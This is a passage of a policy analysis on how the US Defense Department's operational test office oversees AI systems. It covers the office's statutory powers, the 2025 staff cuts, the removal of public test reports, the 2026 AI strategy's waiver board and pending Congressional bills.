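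There is a technical reason for this. A tester can score a classifier by comparing its answers with the labels. When generative AI summarizes an intelligence report, the summary can be good or subtly bad in many ways, so the tester needs a way to judge its quality. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each action changes the situation it faces next, so a fixed set of images can't test it properly.

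But the exclusion now covers some of the department's most important AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cited Operation Epic Fury as evidence that AI is central to American warfighting. It noted that Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. In fiscal year 2024, the test office, DOT&E, was also looking into using large language models to speed up its own evaluations.

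Generative AI is still subject to operational testing under Instruction 5000.98 when the department buys it through its acquisition process, and the 2020 principles still apply too. But it is exempt from the manual's specific procedure, including the independent test dataset, the data cards and the rule that the principles must inform the verdict on effectiveness.

The office has not yet filled the gap. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries as late as July 2026, still shows the December 2024 version of the manual with no changes. The instruction also seems unchanged, since the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* has entries up to April 2026 and lists no revision.

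DOT&E may revise these rules. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals to support faster acquisition, and said it wanted to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the traditional separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Sharing flights and data could save a lot of money and would let operational testers find problems sooner. However, the independent test dataset only works if the developers don't see it, so at least that part of the separation has to remain.

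### What the office has reported about AI

The annual report consists mostly of entries on individual programmes, including uncrewed aircraft such as the Navy's MQ-25 Stingray. It has no chapter on AI or the five principles. The manual makes the principles one input to the verdicts on effectiveness and suitability, and doesn't require a separate score for them. An agency could therefore follow the manual fully and publish a report that doesn't show how traceable the system was.

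The office's general findings on AI are about whether testers are equipped to evaluate it. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report, called for more expertise in software integration and data analytics, which testers need to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and for credible simulated ranges for autonomous systems. The office also planned to study what expertise the department's test workforce lacked after recent staff reductions.

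## What the operational test office can enforce

The AI test manual matters only if the operational test office can make programmes follow it. The office has the most power over major weapon programmes, which need its written approval before operational testing and its report before full production. But the office can't stop the department from fielding a system, even one that has failed its tests. Much of the department's AI is probably outside the major programmes, and the office has had far fewer staff since May 2025.

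### The oversight list, the test plan and the report

The office's powers come mainly from two sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces. Section 139 creates the director's post, and section 4171 governs the operational testing of major programmes.

The office starts by putting a programme on its oversight list. Neither section provides for a list, but section 139 lets the director designate an acquisition programme as "major" for operational testing, whatever it costs. If the director designated the invented drone software, for example, the legal duties on test plans and reports would apply to it. If the office lists a programme without designating it, its authority comes from department policy, which the Secretary can change.

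Operational tests of a major programme can't start until the director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. The AI test manual has most force at this point, because the director can refuse to sign a plan that has no independent test dataset or that tests a classifier only on familiar terrain. The law sets no detailed standard for an adequate plan, so the director may insist on the manual's methods even though the law doesn't require them.

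After the tests, the director must give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. If the drone software scored 95% in an easy test, for example, the director could report the score and still call the test inadequate.

Section 4171 also bars a contractor that helped develop a system from helping to set the criteria for evaluating it. For the largest weapon programmes, it bars the contractor's staff from taking part in the required operational test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. An assessment based only on simulation doesn't count as that test. The manual allows a wholly synthetic independent test dataset, but these programmes would still need a field trial.

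Section 139 gives the director access to all department records the director considers necessary. This access supports the traceable principle, but it doesn't extend to training data that only the contractor holds.

The director sends each report to the Secretary, two under secretaries and the defence committees of Congress. The committees must receive the same text as the Secretary, who can add comments but can't edit the findings. The director can raise a concern directly with the Secretary without anyone's approval.

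### What happens when a system fails

The department can't make a final decision to take a major programme beyond low-rate initial production, a limited first run, until the Secretary and the committees have the director's report. The report doesn't have to be favourable, so a Secretary could approve full production immediately after reading that a system is ineffective.

The department can also field a system before the report exists, but the director must then report "as soon as practicable". Officials told CNN in 2025 that the office had no enforcement mechanism and couldn't legally shut anything down.

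The production rule fits software poorly. A tank factory takes years to go from its first few vehicles to full output, which gives the director time to report. The Army could copy the drone software to every unit overnight, so it isn't obvious what would count as low-rate production.

Section 4171 separately bars full production of a major weapon system until its initial operational testing is complete. This rule uses a narrower definition of a major programme, so it probably wouldn't cover a small programme that the director had designated. If the director designated the drone software, the rules on plan approval and reporting would apply to it, but this one might not.

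The office therefore depends heavily on others acting on what it reports. Congress can cut a programme's funding, a service can fix the fault, and a commander can decline to use the system, but only if they know about the problem.

### AI outside the major programmes

Section 139 defines operational testing as a field test of weapons, equipment or munitions for use in combat. AI that sorts job applications or drafts contracts doesn't obviously fit that definition. The director must "monitor and review" all operational testing in the department, but this duty doesn't require anyone to carry out a test, so there may be no test to review if a headquarters subscribes to a language model.

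The clearest figures on coverage are for the middle tier of acquisition, a route for prototyping and fielding equipment quickly without the usual steps. In February 2026 the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programmes, about 14%, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of these programmes.

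The 14% figure shows how easily a programme can escape central oversight when the law doesn't name its category. It doesn't measure AI coverage, because many middle-tier programmes have little to do with AI, and much AI comes through other routes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live fire testing. It didn't report that any service had done so.

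A programme missing from the list may still get a good test from its own service, but without the office's outside check.

### The 2025 reorganisation

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office on 27 May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" which hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within seven days and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year.

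He also told the office to eliminate any non-statutory functions immediately. Federal law requires the director to set policy for operational testing, but sections 139 and 4171 don't mention AI or the five principles, so an official carrying out the order could reasonably cut the evaluation of the principles first.

The size of the cut depends on whether one counts authorised posts or staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Going from 126 posts to 30 is a cut of 76%. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave a lower starting figure of 82 civilians and 12 military staff, which would make the planned reduction in people just over half.

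Defense News reported that the office later regained some posts and had 45 civilian posts by September 2025. But it had lost two directorates, including the one for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, where work on AI test policy probably belonged.

The recovery was also uneven. According to GAO data, the cyber assessment team fell from ten posts to five and was back to nine by January 2026. The land warfare team, which would presumably oversee the Army's drone software, fell from 19 to four and had recovered only to five.

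The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Not all of the drop was due to the staff cuts, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly four, and some of those posts are administrative.

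In an October 2025 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office complained about the timing of the removals, saying that the department had reported 251 programmes on the list on 5 August and that the test office had removed 94 of them from its website two days later. The new list was dated 31 July.

GAO found that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers told GAO that they had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which matters for drones that must work through jamming. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when contractor support ended, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the data.

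The figures on posts and programmes come from the office's records and are hard to dispute. The warning about risk is weaker evidence. It comes from staff whose office had lost most of its posts, and GAO did not identify a fielded system with a fault that the office had missed because of the cuts. The lack of such a case is only mildly reassuring, since an office with fewer testers is less likely to discover one.

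### Speed, savings and the critics

The department's best argument is that slow testing is also risky. If a unit has to wait two years for software that spots drones, soldiers may die in the meantime. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." DefenseScoop reported that when he announced the reorganisation, he said he wanted "warfighters" to get what they need faster.

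In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Defense Department involve testers earlier, test repeatedly as a design develops and seek regular feedback from users. This approach would suit AI particularly well, because developers may retrain a model often. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five.

But these reforms need testers, because an action officer who joins a programme early, helps write its requirements and returns for several rounds of tests will spend more time on it than one who reviews a finished plan. It is hard to see how the office could work this way on 173 programmes with about a third of its former civilian posts. The argument for faster testing is good, but it doesn't justify cuts this deep.

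The savings argument is weaker. In August 2026 members of Congress were still asking which analysis had produced the $300 million figure. Even if the figure is right, it equals 0.02% of the department's proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027, and one bad weapon programme could easily cost more. Some of the work might also move to the services instead of disappearing.

Critics of the 2025 cuts to the office point out that Congress created it after failures such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which did badly in tests. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". Some press reports suggested that the department was retaliating because the office had put Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project, on its oversight list. The department denied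 this and said it was removing redundancies.

### The removal of public reports

The office can't block a system, so it relies on people reading its findings. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a non-profit watchdog. The link to the current oversight list now requires a Common Access Card, which the department issues to its personnel and some contractors.

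The department said it removed the reports to strengthen operational security. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This worry has some merit, since AI can quickly connect small details across thousands of pages. But the old reports had been public for years, and any competent intelligence service would already have copies. POGO found that many files were still on the department's website in mid-August for anyone who knew the address, and it posted its own archive. Restricting future reports might protect some information, but removing the links to old ones mainly inconveniences the public.

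The removal may also be illegal. Section 139 requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report with no limits on its distribution, but it doesn't mention a website. POGO argued that a separate law requires the department to post the reports it sends Congress on a public website, and that a wish for better security doesn't override that law.

Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August, urging him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also asked 26 questions, including how the office adds programmes to its list and removes them, and whether it had cut more of them since 2025. The answers were due on 26 August. Defense News covered the request on 31 August without mentioning a reply.

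### The January 2026 AI strategy and what a waiver could reach

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put more pressure on testing. It set a goal of deploying new AI models within 30 days of release and created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive non-statutory requirements, including those on testing. It also restated Responsible AI, with an emphasis on models that have no ideological tuning and no supplier policies restricting lawful military use. A model could meet both conditions and still be unreliable, for example by missing half the trucks it is supposed to detect.

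Thirty days is sometimes long enough for a test. If testers already had 400 good scenes for the drone software, they could run a new model on them in an afternoon and spend the rest of the month flying it with a crew. They would probably run out of time if they first had to collect scenes and write a plan. The manual excludes generative AI, so for language models the board wouldn't even need to waive the requirement for an independent test dataset.

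The board's limit is the line between law and policy. On a plain reading, it falls roughly here:

| Requirement | Source | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Director's approval of a major programme's test plan | Section 4171 | No |
| Completed operational testing before full production of a major weapon | Section 4171 | No |
| Director's report on the tests | Section 4171 | No |
| Director's access to department records | Section 139 | No |
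| Evaluation of the five principles | AI test manual | Yes |
| Independent test dataset, data cards and model cards | AI test manual | Yes |
| Criteria for retesting after fielding | AI test manual | Yes |
| Operational testing of programmes that don't count as major | Mostly Instruction 5000.98 | Probably |
| Special rules for autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Probably |

The board could waive nearly everything specific to AI. The director writes test policy "by authority of the Secretary of Defense", so it would be hard to argue that a board acting for the Secretary can't set that policy aside.

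If the board waived the independent test dataset for a major programme, such as an AI-guided missile, the director could still refuse to approve the test plan as inadequate without one. The board couldn't overrule that refusal, because the director's power to approve test plans comes from statute. It is less certain that a director would use this power, because the President can remove the director and need only tell Congress why.

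The strategy doesn't seem to have ended the 2020 principles or the Pathway. The department still listed the AI test manual in July 2026, and GAO's October review treated the Pathway's unfinished tasks as current work. The department also agreed to give the Responsible AI council a charter, which suggests it hasn't abandoned the plan. A presidential memorandum such as NSPM-11, from June 2026, could also change department policy on AI, but only Congress can repeal sections 139 and 4171.

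Congress should learn of any waivers through the director's annual report. Section 139 requires the report to assess waivers of testing requirements during the fiscal year, any concerns they raise and what the department is doing about them. The report for fiscal year 2026, which covers the board's first months, is due by 31 January 2027.

### What Congress has changed and may change next

In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress required the Secretary to request "sufficient" money for the office to do its legal duties. It also let the director hire help from federally funded research centres, as the amended text in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* shows. These changes address some of the damage from May 2025, but "sufficient" is vague and the law sets no minimum number of staff. The act also requires operational testing to support the objectives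 of the acquisition system, which officials could cite to push for faster tests.

Congress also asked for a report, due within 60 days of its 2026 appropriations act, on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not delivered it by May 2026. GAO then suggested that lawmakers consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes, and whether the department needs its own store of test data.

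The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the office's deputy directors and on a repository for test data. The Senate committee's bill could matter more for AI. Under that bill, if the department sets up a command for robotic and autonomous systems, its commander would become the main operational test authority for those systems, according to PolicyRisk. The commander could also buy limited numbers of prototypes, which might speed up testing but would give the same person a role in both acquiring systems and judging them. By mid-September the House had passed its bill 216 to 212, and the Senate had voted against taking up its own. POGO expected negotiators to start reconciling the two.
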